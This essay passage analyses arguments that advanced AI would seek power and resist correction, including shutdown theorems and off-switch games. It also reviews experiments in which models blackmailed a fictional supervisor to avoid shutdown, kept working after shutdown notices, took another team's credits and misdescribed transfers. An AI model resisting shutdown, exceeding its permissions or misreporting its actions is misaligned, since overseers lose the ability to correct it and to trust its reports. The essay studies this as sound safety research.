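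This exception matters because the high-confidence arguments are about a machine that could gain nearly absolute power. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence can defeat humanity, so the difficulty of ranking options is a weak objection to their argument. It is a much better objection to predictions about AI systems that would have to compete with governments, companies and one another. The claim that a superintelligence would win also supports the claim that it would try, so evidence that people could defend themselves counts against both.

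As with the reward button, the appeal of attempting a takeover depends on what the agent would get otherwise. An agent that expects to get nearly everything it wants by cooperating should attempt a takeover only if it is almost sure to succeed.

Tarsney's model covers agents that care about how things end up. But an agent might also care about how they got that way, and seizing power would prevent it from bringing about a world in which nobody ever seized power. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to power-seeking would make takeover less than certain. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power-seeking than attracted to it. That is fair if we know nothing, but developers will presumably try to train the aversion.

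An agent can also have power in his sense without taking anything from anyone else. If friends are ordering pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney says that a 50-50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. That is true, but an argument that doom is 95 percent likely needs a much higher probability.

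### A reason to do this rather than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin examines Bostrom's seemingly obvious premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote nearly any goal. Promoting a goal presumably means making success more likely than it would be under some alternative, so we have to specify that alternative.

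We can't define promoting a goal as making success more likely than doing nothing would. Suppose Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it if he does nothing, but will lose it if he does anything at all. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Comparing an action with what Artie would do if he didn't take it doesn't work either. Suppose an email to either the department chair or the dean would get him the job, and he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair then guarantees him the job without making it any more likely.

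Sharadin solves this by naming the alternative each time an action is said to promote a goal. Writing to the chair promotes Artie's goal compared with writing to the college president, who would turn him down, but not compared with writing to the dean. Sharadin argues that this removes the support for Bostrom's premise, and that the main rival account of promotion doesn't restore it.

For example, an AI that wants to prove a theorem might have no chance of succeeding if it does nothing, a 90 percent chance if it rents a data center, and an 85 percent chance if it seizes every computer on Earth and people fight back. Seizing the computers promotes its goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with renting.

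This is a problem for anyone who argues from the usefulness claim, but less so for the best-plan claim, which already involves comparing a plan with all the alternatives, as Yudkowsky did with his $20,000 plane ticket.

Sharadin also thinks that any dangerous convergent reasons are probably very weak, although his argument here doesn't rely on this. A weak reason to take over would matter little to a system with strong reasons not to, but it could be decisive for a system that has no reason to leave people in charge.

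The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly suggest that AI systems might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. They compare these systems to countries, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they place at least some value on the people living in them. But countries also leave one another alone because wars are expensive and they might lose, which wouldn't restrain a superintelligence that was sure to win.

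Many philosophers have used convergent reasons to support more hopeful conclusions. Sharadin cites Kant, who on one reading thought we have a reason to help others because people, whatever their goals, have limited abilities and will sometimes need help. That reason would be much weaker for a superintelligence that did not need our help.

### How much misalignment is enough

Whether a system takes over therefore depends on how much it values the things it would sacrifice. Thorstad sets out what he calls the argument from misalignment:

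1. Humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned artificial agents.
2. Misaligned agents would be likely to pursue certain values so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.
3. Therefore, a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values that far.

If "misaligned" includes the AI that slightly overvalues green tea, the first premise is easy to accept and the second is doubtful; the reverse is true under a stricter definition.

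Thorstad suggests two degrees of misalignment that might be enough for an agent to choose takeover. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent sees some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, it values other things so much that an amount it could realistically get would outweigh the badness of disempowering people.

Suppose a system counts the harm that a takeover would do to people as a loss of 100. It would not choose takeover for a gain of 10, but it would for a gain of a million, even though it gives the harm the same weight in both cases. If it counted the harm as a loss of only 1, it would choose takeover even for a gain of 10, because it underweights the harm.

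The gain from a takeover has to be the extra amount beyond what the system could get peacefully. If taking over would bring it a million and trading with people would bring it 999,950, takeover adds only 50, and the system should decline.

The choice also depends on whether the system's goals have diminishing returns. If it values every paperclip at 1, then a million paperclips are worth far more than the loss of 100. If n paperclips are instead worth 10 × log₁₀(n), a million are worth only 60, and the system declines. But it would still take over for more than ten billion paperclips. The 10^55 that Yudkowsky imagines an unopposed machine making would be worth 550. Diminishing returns reliably prevent takeover only if the total value has a low enough ceiling. If no number of paperclips could be worth more than 50, the system would decline however many it could make.

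Swamping can therefore happen even in a system that cares about people a great deal. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the system counts the harm to people as a loss of 100 million, 10^55 paperclips still far outweigh that harm. The system might not even spare people after taking over. Greenblatt estimated that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources an AI could reach, but a billionth of 10^55 paperclips is 10^46, which is still far more than 100 million. Slight kindness protects people only if the system's concern for them is large compared with the value it places on everything else it could gain, so a fixed amount of concern might not be enough.

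However, a system that underweights the harm of takeover won't always choose takeover. A system that counts the harm as a million when it should count it as a billion is badly wrong, but it would still decline a takeover with a gain of 10.

A system could also value human welfare correctly but put too little value on human control. Clark points out that the people who can override an AI may be a tiny part of the population whose welfare it cares about. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people can override it, and it adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight. Harming only those 8,000 would count a millionth as much as doing the same harm to everyone. The system might also be able to prevent an override without harming anyone.

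Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misaligned goals and that developers will miss some of them, but he doubts that many will be this severe. In one example, a system learned to chop down trees as fast as it could because trees were plentiful in training, and it then deforested places where they were scarce. He notes that many such examples involve very simple systems. Thorstad expects AI to make fewer and smaller mistakes of this kind as it becomes more capable and learns from a wider range of situations, much as people do.

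That seems reasonable for situations that resemble the training. But two systems that could never make more than a thousand paperclips during training could behave identically there, even if one would stop caring about making more after ten thousand and the other never would. Broad training might still teach a system not to disempower people, regardless of how much it values paperclips. To reach 95 percent confidence, an argument would have to show that such training nearly always fails to teach this.

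### Chatbot answers as evidence of restraint

Part of Thorstad's evidence that such an education can work is that GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumors, as a superintelligence does in an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the example, the superintelligence is told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives tumors to every living person so that it can run trials. Thorstad replies that this would be a serious danger if developers had to write a goal into a machine as a simple formula, but that language models understand that an instruction comes with unstated limits.

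GPT-4o's answer is good evidence for that reply. It listed sensible strategies before Thorstad mentioned tumors, which is more informative than its later refusal, because asking whether it would infect everyone makes the moral problem obvious. Thorstad told it that curing cancer was its only aim, but its answer still took saving lives and preventing suffering into account, so giving a chatbot a single goal in a prompt evidently doesn't make it disregard everything else.

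The refusal is much weaker evidence about goals that a system acquires during training, because nothing was at stake. Thorstad himself says that a system that wanted to disempower people would hardly benefit from telling us, so a deceptive system would refuse too.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and never open the chests. It said no, because the game gives points for opening chests and hoarding keys would be inefficient. This shows that the model understood the purpose of the game, but it isn't evidence of restraint, since a ruthless player would give the same answer. Evidence of restraint has to come from cases where a system could better achieve its goals by harming someone, and preferably from what it does rather than what it says it would do.

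### Amodei's objection

In a 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized the argument that misaligned power-seeking makes catastrophe inevitable. He thinks pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and that they implicitly assume an AI is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursues it in a clean, consequentialist way, choosing whatever actions lead to the best results. He says Anthropic's research on introspection and personas has found its models to be far more psychologically complex. He also thinks people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat stories about it turn out to be wrong. He still regards power-seeking as a real risk and defends what he considers a more moderate version of the argument.

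*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar objection from biology. Instrumental convergence scenarios tend to involve an agent with one goal that determines all its others, whereas living things have several values and must make trade-offs, compromise or choose partly at random.

Amodei's point about a single goal doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which the machine may have ten million preferences. An agent can have many values and still be a maximizer. A buyer who always trades off price, size and location in the same way is still choosing the house with the highest total score. Having several values protects people only if at least one of those values is about people and carries enough weight. But Amodei's other point, about how systems pursue their goals, does apply, because the book's argument depends on a machine that finds good plans and carries them out.

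One critic replied that instrumental convergence describes something real about economics, biology, computer security and many kinds of competition. Present systems may not behave this way, but they aren't very powerful, so the theory could still be right about systems that are. The critic also argued that an AI without these tendencies wouldn't be powerful enough for what people want from it. Even if someone built one that was powerful enough, someone else could probably build a more powerful, power-seeking one with less effort.

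Another reader defended Amodei with the example of an AI that writes software. It might understand that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing the program, and still write the code. Training might have shaped it to do the sorts of things that produce good code, rather than to search for the actions most likely to get the software written. A system that did search that way would have to consider takeover. People, too, can agree that an argument for seizing power is logically sound, feel no desire to act on it and go back to work.

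The reader acknowledged that people also reason about consequences, and that nobody could have put a person on the moon without doing so. But experts often do better by relying on trained judgment than by working everything out from first principles. The critic answered that we should look at ruthless competition with few limits on what anyone can win or lose, where reasoning about consequences helps most.

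Amodei's objection undermines a claim of inevitability. The programming example shows how a system could be very useful without acting on every incentive it understands. But it doesn't show that the same would be true if people asked the system to run a company or win a war, where the useful actions are themselves ways of gaining power.

The critic argues, plausibly, that somebody could build a more powerful and dangerous competitor even if most systems are safe. But to conclude that catastrophe is nearly certain, the pessimist also has to show that somebody would build it, that nobody would stop them in time, and that the safer systems couldn't contain it.

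### Must a capable system be a consistent maximizer?

Omohundro expected self-improving AI to become a consistent maximizer because inconsistency is wasteful. Training might remove the same waste. Tarsney assumes his agents maximize expected utility, but he is skeptical of this argument for that assumption.

Representing an agent as an expected-utility maximizer requires several assumptions about its preferences. One is that they are complete: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose you can't decide between a job as a teacher and one as a nurse. If you were exactly indifferent, an extra dollar for teaching would make you prefer it. If you still can't decide, your preferences are incomplete. Clark says his argument doesn't apply to agents with incomplete or cyclic preferences.

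An agent can avoid trading its way to a worse option without having a preference between every pair of options. If you have no preference between the teaching job and the nursing job, you could give up the teaching job with the extra dollar for the nursing job, then give up the nursing job for the teaching job without the dollar, and end up with something you like less than what you started with. You can avoid this by remembering what you have turned down and refusing to take anything worse.

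Even if training removed every inconsistency, the system wouldn't necessarily take over. An AI that always leaves humans in charge could be maximizing a utility function that gives human control an enormous value. We can't infer a system's goals just from the fact that its choices are consistent. An inconsistent system could also be dangerous, as inconsistent people have often been when they seized power.

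Consistency matters more for predicting what a system will do once we know its goals. A consistent maximizer will take over if that is its best plan and it can find the plan. A less consistent system might fail to notice the plan, or notice it and do nothing. So Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that a system indifferent to people would nearly always be consistent enough to try to take over when it had a good chance of winning, though they don't need to show that every capable system becomes a perfect maximizer.

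One argument for this is that a system with limited ambitions might create another with fewer limits. Imagine an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips in a bin but is lazy, meaning it slightly dislikes its every thought and action. It wouldn't bother to build a fortress around the bin, but it could rent a server, copy itself and delete the laziness from the copy, which would work tirelessly to protect the paperclips. This plan makes sense if the AI dislikes only its own effort and copying itself is easy, but not if it also dislikes what the copy would do or considers 32 paperclips in an unguarded bin good enough.

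## Checking the claim that AI systems would resist correction

A system could resist correction without trying to take over. It might ignore a shutdown command, hide a copy of itself or mislead the people about to retrain it, and leave the rest of the world alone. The correction step needs the claim that avoiding shutdown or retraining is part of the best plan for most goals. Thorstad objected that the theorems of Turner and colleagues concern shutdown and not the disempowerment of humanity. This is a gap in the case for takeover, but theorems about shutdown are still relevant to the correction step.

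High-confidence doom arguments need the claim that AI systems would resist correction, because a wrong goal would be much less dangerous if people could fix it later. In 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues set out conditions for a corrigible system, which Thorstad (2026) lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Such a system would tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control as it changed. Most of the later work covers only shutdown. Thorstad narrows the question further, to whether a system would accept shutdown when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. Evidence that a system ignored its operators to finish a spreadsheet wouldn't show that it would resist shutdown in that case.

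### A choice about a switch

Suppose an agent values a finished task at 1 and an unfinished one at 0. There is a 20 percent chance that its operators will shut it down before it finishes. It can disable its off switch and be sure of finishing, but the time and effort this takes reduce the value it gets by 0.05.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.80 × 1 = 0.80
- Disable the switch: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

The agent disables the switch. Now suppose training has also made it averse to disobedience, so that it counts disobeying as a loss of 0.20. The value of disabling the switch then falls from 0.95 to 0.75, below the value of leaving it alone, so the agent leaves it alone.

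Disabling the switch raises the chance of finishing from 80 to 100 percent in both cases, so the incentive is the same even though the choice is different.

But the aversion is only just strong enough. If the chance of shutdown rose above 25 percent, the agent would disable the switch. It would do the same if the task were worth 2 instead of 1, since leaving the switch alone would then be worth 1.60 and disabling it 1.75. And if the agent became capable enough to disable the switch without effort, the two options in the original case would tie at 0.80. An aversion that works in training could therefore fail when more is at stake or resistance gets easier.

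### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Soares and colleagues looked for a way to modify an agent's utility function so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) write that an agent modified this way is at best indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

The example shows why this is fragile if the aversion is replaced with a bonus that the agent gets whenever its operators shut it down. With a bonus of 1, the agent does equally well whether or not it finishes. If the bonus is too small, it gains by disabling the switch, and if the bonus is too large, it gains by getting itself shut down. When either kind of interference costs 0.05, any bonus between 0.75 and about 1.06 keeps the agent from interfering. When interference is free, the bonus has to be exactly 1. Even then, the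 agent has no reason to repair a broken switch, though doing so was one of the conditions for corrigibility.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, discusses a version in which the bonus adjusts automatically to keep the agent indifferent. He thinks it shows some promise but notes that Soares and colleagues had already found several ways such an agent could still fail to shut down when people wanted it to.

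### Uncertainty about what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. They prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

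Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average because the human will stop the action if it would do harm, so the off switch helps this robot achieve its goal.

But people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly 30 percent of the time, waiting is worth 3, which is still better than acting. If the human is wrong half the time, waiting is worth only 1, so the robot acts without asking. With these payoffs, a robot that favors an action will wait only if the human's chance of error is lower than the chance that the action is harmful. A robot that was 99 percent sure its action was harmless would bypass anyone who was wrong more than 1 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model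 human error more realistically, with fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but find the same kind of trade-off. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

A superintelligence might trust our judgment no more than we trust a toddler's, and so bypass its off switch. That would do no harm if it were right about what we wanted, but if it were confidently wrong, it would bypass the switch just when we needed it. Developers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be bad at choosing actions to propose. "The Off-Switch Game" finds that this problem gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from. It also warns that a robot with another way to learn what people want might disable the switch first, learn, and then decide.

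Newer versions of the game support the same caution. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, a 2025 paper, again finds that when the human is only partly rational, the robot has to be uncertain if it is to leave the switch alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) goes further, because in it a robot can do better by not asking even when the human is perfectly rational. In one example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The robot knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

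| | Computer runs 1.0 | Computer runs 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Code for 1.0 | 3 | −1 |
| Code for 2.0 | −5 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the question. They will then say yes only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the robot runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the person knows from the question that the code is newer and can answer correctly. This policy raises the average to 1.75 and is the best one for the person, even though it gives them no chance to object half the time.

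These games give the robot the goal of helping people, which MIRI thinks developers don't know how to do. They show that a robot with this goal can reason about consequences and still want to keep its off switch, but not that a robot with some other goal would. A paperclip maximizer could learn exactly what people wanted and have no reason to care.

### What Thornley proves

Thornley's theorems cover a wider range of goals. He asks when an agent would reliably interfere with a shutdown button, either to keep it from being pressed or to get it pressed.

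The first theorem applies when interfering changes only the chance that someone presses the button. It assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of getting what it prefers, and has no aversion to interfering as such, along with some standard assumptions about consistency. Such an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and try to cause it if it prefers the outcome in which someone presses the button.

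The second theorem implies that useful agents will usually have one of these preferences. For example, an agent that discovers facts might always prefer more facts to fewer when comparing lives of the same length. If it could discover anywhere from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If its preferences are complete and consistent, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs. In the rest, it will prefer one life to the other and therefore care whether the button is pressed.

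The third theorem is about what an agent will give up to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now. If shutdown would prevent it from discovering the 101, it will give up the 50 to avoid shutdown. More patient agents will give up more, and Thornley argues that patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

The first theorem predicts what an agent will choose, which is a stronger claim than that staying on would be useful. But it doesn't apply to the agent in the earlier example, which was averse to interfering and counted disobedience as a loss of 0.20. Thornley considers training agents to have such an aversion but gives two reasons not to rely on it. The aversion might be too narrow. Developers could train an agent not to block the button and find that it had learned no aversion to making threats, building a decoy button or getting another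 agent to block the real one. The aversion might also be too weak, as the 0.20 penalty was when the task was worth 2.

#### Thorstad's dog

Thorstad replies that Thornley's agent hasn't received a request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than drop it, but it drops it when he asks because it prefers that to disobeying him. Similarly, an AI might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. The request could also warn the AI that its actions were about to cause a disaster, which would give it a reason to stop even if it didn't care about obeying. Thorstad adds that his dog won't eat him even though it doesn't always obey him. He grants that it may be hard to build an AI that always does what we want, but denies that this makes it likely to cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

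This is a good reply if the system cares about people at least somewhat. If it doesn't, a request to stop can make it more likely to resist. Suppose the agent with the 0.20 aversion hears its operators ask it to stop, and concludes that the chance of shutdown has risen from 20 to 90 percent. Leaving the switch alone is now worth only 0.10, while disabling it is still worth 0.75. Thorstad is right that Thornley's theorems don't establish that systems will be this indifferent to people. The book bases that premise on its claims about training.

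### An agent that ignores how long it will run

The second and third theorems assume complete preferences, so Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes building agents with incomplete preferences. These agents have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST, where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life. Such an agent might prefer more paperclips to fewer between two lives of the same length. But it would have no preference between a short life and a long one, however many paperclips each contained, and would choose between them at random.

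Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will act as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it gets shut down. Even without an aversion to disobedience, it would then compare disabling the switch with leaving it alone separately for each length of life. Disabling the switch leaves it with −0.05 instead of 0 if shutdown comes early, and with 0.95 instead of 1 if it doesn't. Disabling is worse either way, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The main attraction of the proposal is that it works even if the agent's goal is bad. But if disabling the switch didn't reduce these values, the agent would have no reason to prefer either option.

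Thornley thinks POST would be easier to train than obedience because it is simpler. To train it, developers would give an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and keep it from observing or remembering the lengths it had chosen before. In 2026, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues used this method to train agents in small grid worlds. According to Thorstad, the agents became nearly neutral about how long they ran and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

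Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game, or press a button that makes the game longer and collect 100. An ordinary agent will press the button, while one that is neutral about length will press it half the time and average 50.5 coins. Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to that of a tax dodger who decides he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues are aware of this problem. Losing about half the coins could be reasonable if the system might otherwise kill everyone, but Thorstad doubts the danger is great enough to justify the loss, and a company with less cautious competitors might not accept it either.

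An agent might also come to complete its preferences to avoid trades that leave it worse off. Thornley answers that it can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it. A more serious limit is that POST concerns only shutdown, while corrigibility also includes accepting changes to one's goals. Other researchers are combining the two approaches. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a December 2025 paper, adds a shutdown instruction to a game in which the robot tries to satisfy human preferences. The aim is for the robot's preferences about the task to be independent of its preferences about shutdown.

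### Is corrigibility anti-natural?

In item 23 of his list, Yudkowsky writes that "corrigibility is anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning". This could mean that there is an incentive to resist correction, that training against it is hard, or that training against it will almost certainly fail.

The claim that AI systems would have an incentive to resist correction has good support. Staying on helps with most tasks that shutdown would interrupt, and Thornley's theorems show how easily this can affect what an agent does. But if "anti-natural" means that reasoning about consequences itself opposes correction, the off-switch game is a counterexample. The robot in that game reasons only about consequences, and it leaves its off switch enabled because of its goal and its uncertainty.

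Training against the incentive is also plausibly hard. Thornley gives two reasons, and Arbital describes a third, the nearest unblocked strategy problem. If developers modify an AI's goal to rule out one kind of resistance, its new best plan may be the most similar kind they forgot to rule out. For instance, an AI that values having an off switch might build a successor without one. Thorstad expects training to generalize better than this. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes doesn't need a separate lesson about albino snakes, and he thinks current models learn general features of situations similarly. That is a good reason to expect some generalization, but he admits that models still make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and an AI looking for a way around its training could seek out situations where the training fails.

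A high-confidence conclusion depends on the claim that training will almost surely fail. Suppose developers will certainly give a superintelligence a goal that would lead it to kill everyone unless they corrected it, and that they would always correct it in time if it let them. A 95 percent chance of catastrophe then requires training for corrigibility to fail at least 95 percent of the time. If a trained aversion and Thornley's design each had an independent 10 percent chance of working, both would fail only 81 percent of the time. The requirement is looser if people might not use a working switch in time. If there were only a 50 percent chance that they would, training could succeed 10 percent of the time and the chance of catastrophe would still be 95 percent.

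Yudkowsky does make this stronger claim in item 24, on MIRI's website, where he says that trained corrigibility is "incredibly likely to break" far outside the situations an AI was trained on, although he considers it less hopeless than giving an AI exactly the right values. He supports the claim with the comparison to 222 + 222 = 555 and with MIRI's failed search for a formula. The comparison doesn't fit an agent that cares enough about obeying. The failed search is some evidence that the problem is hard, but it came before Thornley's proposal, and a trained system might accept correction without anyone having a formula for why.

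Yudkowsky adds that many lines of reasoning against correction may appear only at high levels of intelligence. That possibility justifies uncertainty about very intelligent systems, but not 95 percent confidence that they will resist. Thornley concludes more cautiously that developers can't currently be confident that a trained aversion to interfering with the button would be general or strong enough, which is compatible with a substantial chance that it would be.

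## Checking the claims against the behaviour of AI systems

Researchers can't experiment on a superintelligence, but they can put existing language models in situations where money, access or staying switched on would help the models, and see what the models do. Researchers usually run the model as an agent, which can read files, type commands and work through a long task without a person approving each step.

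The results are hard to interpret because different tendencies can produce the same action. Suppose an agent assigned to keep a company's website running uses up its budget and takes another team's money without permission. It may be overreaching only to complete its task, in which case it would stop seeking money once the job was done. Or it may be pursuing lasting control, in which case it would keep the money for later use even if the website suffered. Evidence of the second tendency would support the takeover step much more strongly.

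### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's agentic misalignment study (Aengus Lynch and colleagues, 2025). In the version Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from across the industry sometimes did similar things in the study's scenarios. The highest blackmail rate it reports is 96 percent, for Claude Opus 4.

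The model may instead have been playing a part. The emails gave it a reason and the means to blackmail someone, as a thriller would. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, warn that in tests built on fictional stories, it can be unclear whether a model is behaving as it would in real work or going along with the story. They also note that how strongly the models in the blackmail study believed they were being tested affected what they did. The study therefore shows that models can harm someone to avoid shutdown, but it gives little evidence of how often they would.

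Anthropic then changed its training. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The training scenarios were deliberately unlike the test. In them the user, not the AI, faces an ethically ambiguous situation and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or undermining oversight. Because the effect of the training carried over to a different kind of scenario, this is better evidence for Thorstad's view of training than if Anthropic had trained its models on the blackmail emails.

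The drop from 96 percent to zero comes from one test in a fictional office. It shows that training can remove a convergent behavior in that setting, which is some evidence against the idea that training hardly works. But a follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog, which explored simulated workplaces more broadly, found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. The test also doesn't address Yudkowsky's prediction that trained corrigibility would break far outside the situations an AI was trained on.

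### Ignoring a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of math problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

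Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67 percent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 percent only when they told it that shutdown came before "literally any other instruction".

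Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives the rival explanation. DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same setup and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main goal. It stopped resisting once the team specified in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that three leading models also stopped resisting when the team explained that the models were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. This is the most telling result, because a model that cared about its own survival should have resisted more when it learned that it was about to be wiped.

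Ambiguous instructions don't explain all of the resistance, since Grok 4 kept resisting after fairly clear ones. Thorstad says the problem lies largely with that one model. That is true of the results with clearer instructions, but three models resisted nearly every time without them.

Even if the models were only trying to finish their math, they behaved like the coffee robot that disables its off switch. They were easy to correct because their goal came from a prompt, so another sentence in the prompt could override it. If training had given a model a goal of its own, a sentence might not be enough. The experiment shows how such a goal could lead to resistance, but not that any of these models had one.

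The experiment by Schlatter and colleagues therefore supports a pursuit claim about staying on long enough to finish an assigned task. As Thorstad points out, nothing in the experiment could have caused significant harm, so it doesn't answer his question about shutdown before a catastrophe.

### Measuring convergent behavior directly

Two benchmarks from 2026 test for these tendencies in settings closer to ordinary work. *SysAdmin* (2026), from Propensity Labs, has leading models administer a Linux system in a sealed test environment. It counts an action as power-seeking only if the model gains resources, evades oversight or resists termination beyond what its task requires. The estimated rates of power-seeking, corrected for bias using human-labeled examples, ranged from 0 to about 5 percent across models.

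To check that the test could detect power-seeking, the researchers explicitly told models to seek power. The test caught every case, though a model trying to hide its power-seeking might be harder to catch. Gaming the task's specification and resisting changes to goals were both more pronounced than power-seeking, and the resistance matters for the correction step.

*Instrumental Choices* gives more detail about causes. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built seven office tasks, such as submitting a computing job before a deadline or keeping a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team. They ran ten models three times on each task under eight sets of conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 percent).

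The behaviour varied widely between models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 percent, while the other eight models together did so in 2.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Of the 86 cases, 73 occurred in three of the seven tasks.

The conditions help to explain why models took the shortcut:

| Change in conditions | Effect on the rate, in percentage points |
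|---|---|
| Official procedure can't succeed | +15.7 |
| Rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Rules are vague | +4.8 |
| Success is critical | 0.0 |
| Existential framing added to critical stakes | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut no longer helps with the task | −7.6 |

The last row is good evidence that usefulness itself affects what models do, because the shortcut was permitted in both cases and models almost never took it when it didn't help with the task. The two rows above it are evidence against models having a general concern with survival, because dramatic framing made no difference.

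The differences between these figures imply that 18 of the 86 cases happened where the rules allowed the shortcut and 14 where the rules were vague. The other 54 broke a clear rule, and 37 of those happened where the official procedure couldn't succeed. Most models that took a shortcut had tried the official procedure first. When the same 500 credits were missing, GLM-5.1 took them from another team and said that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

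Some models also misdescribed what they had done, as when Gemini 3 Flash called one unauthorized transfer "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't take this as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no coherent planning against users. They also say their results don't by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. The results do support a narrower pursuit claim, that some models will break a rule when that is the only way to finish a job.

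### Why test rates aren't rates in use

A test rate measures how often a model misbehaves in situations that the test's designers chose. To estimate how often it misbehaves in actual use, we would also have to know how often such situations come up.

Suppose one conversation in a million resembles the scenario with the fictional company and the affair, and a model blackmails someone in 96 percent of those. Blackmail would be rare, at about one in a million conversations, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 96 cases daily.

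The average rate on the more realistic benchmark also depends on how many tasks can't be finished properly. Models took the forbidden shortcut 1.9 percent of the time in the ordinary version of the tasks and 17.6 percent of the time when the official procedure couldn't succeed. If 1 percent of real jobs were impossible to finish properly, the average would be 2.1 percent, and if half of them were, it would be 9.8 percent. The overall figure of 5.1 percent comes from a mixture the researchers chose to compare conditions.

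Test rates can also be too low. One Gemini 3.1 Pro transcript contains the sentence "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." Clear remarks of this kind appeared in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, but a model could suspect a test without writing it down. Even a test with no shortcuts in 168 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8 percent, if the runs were independent.

Counts of real incidents have a different problem, which is that they don't give a rate on their own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. Calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks agents completed over the same period.

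### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

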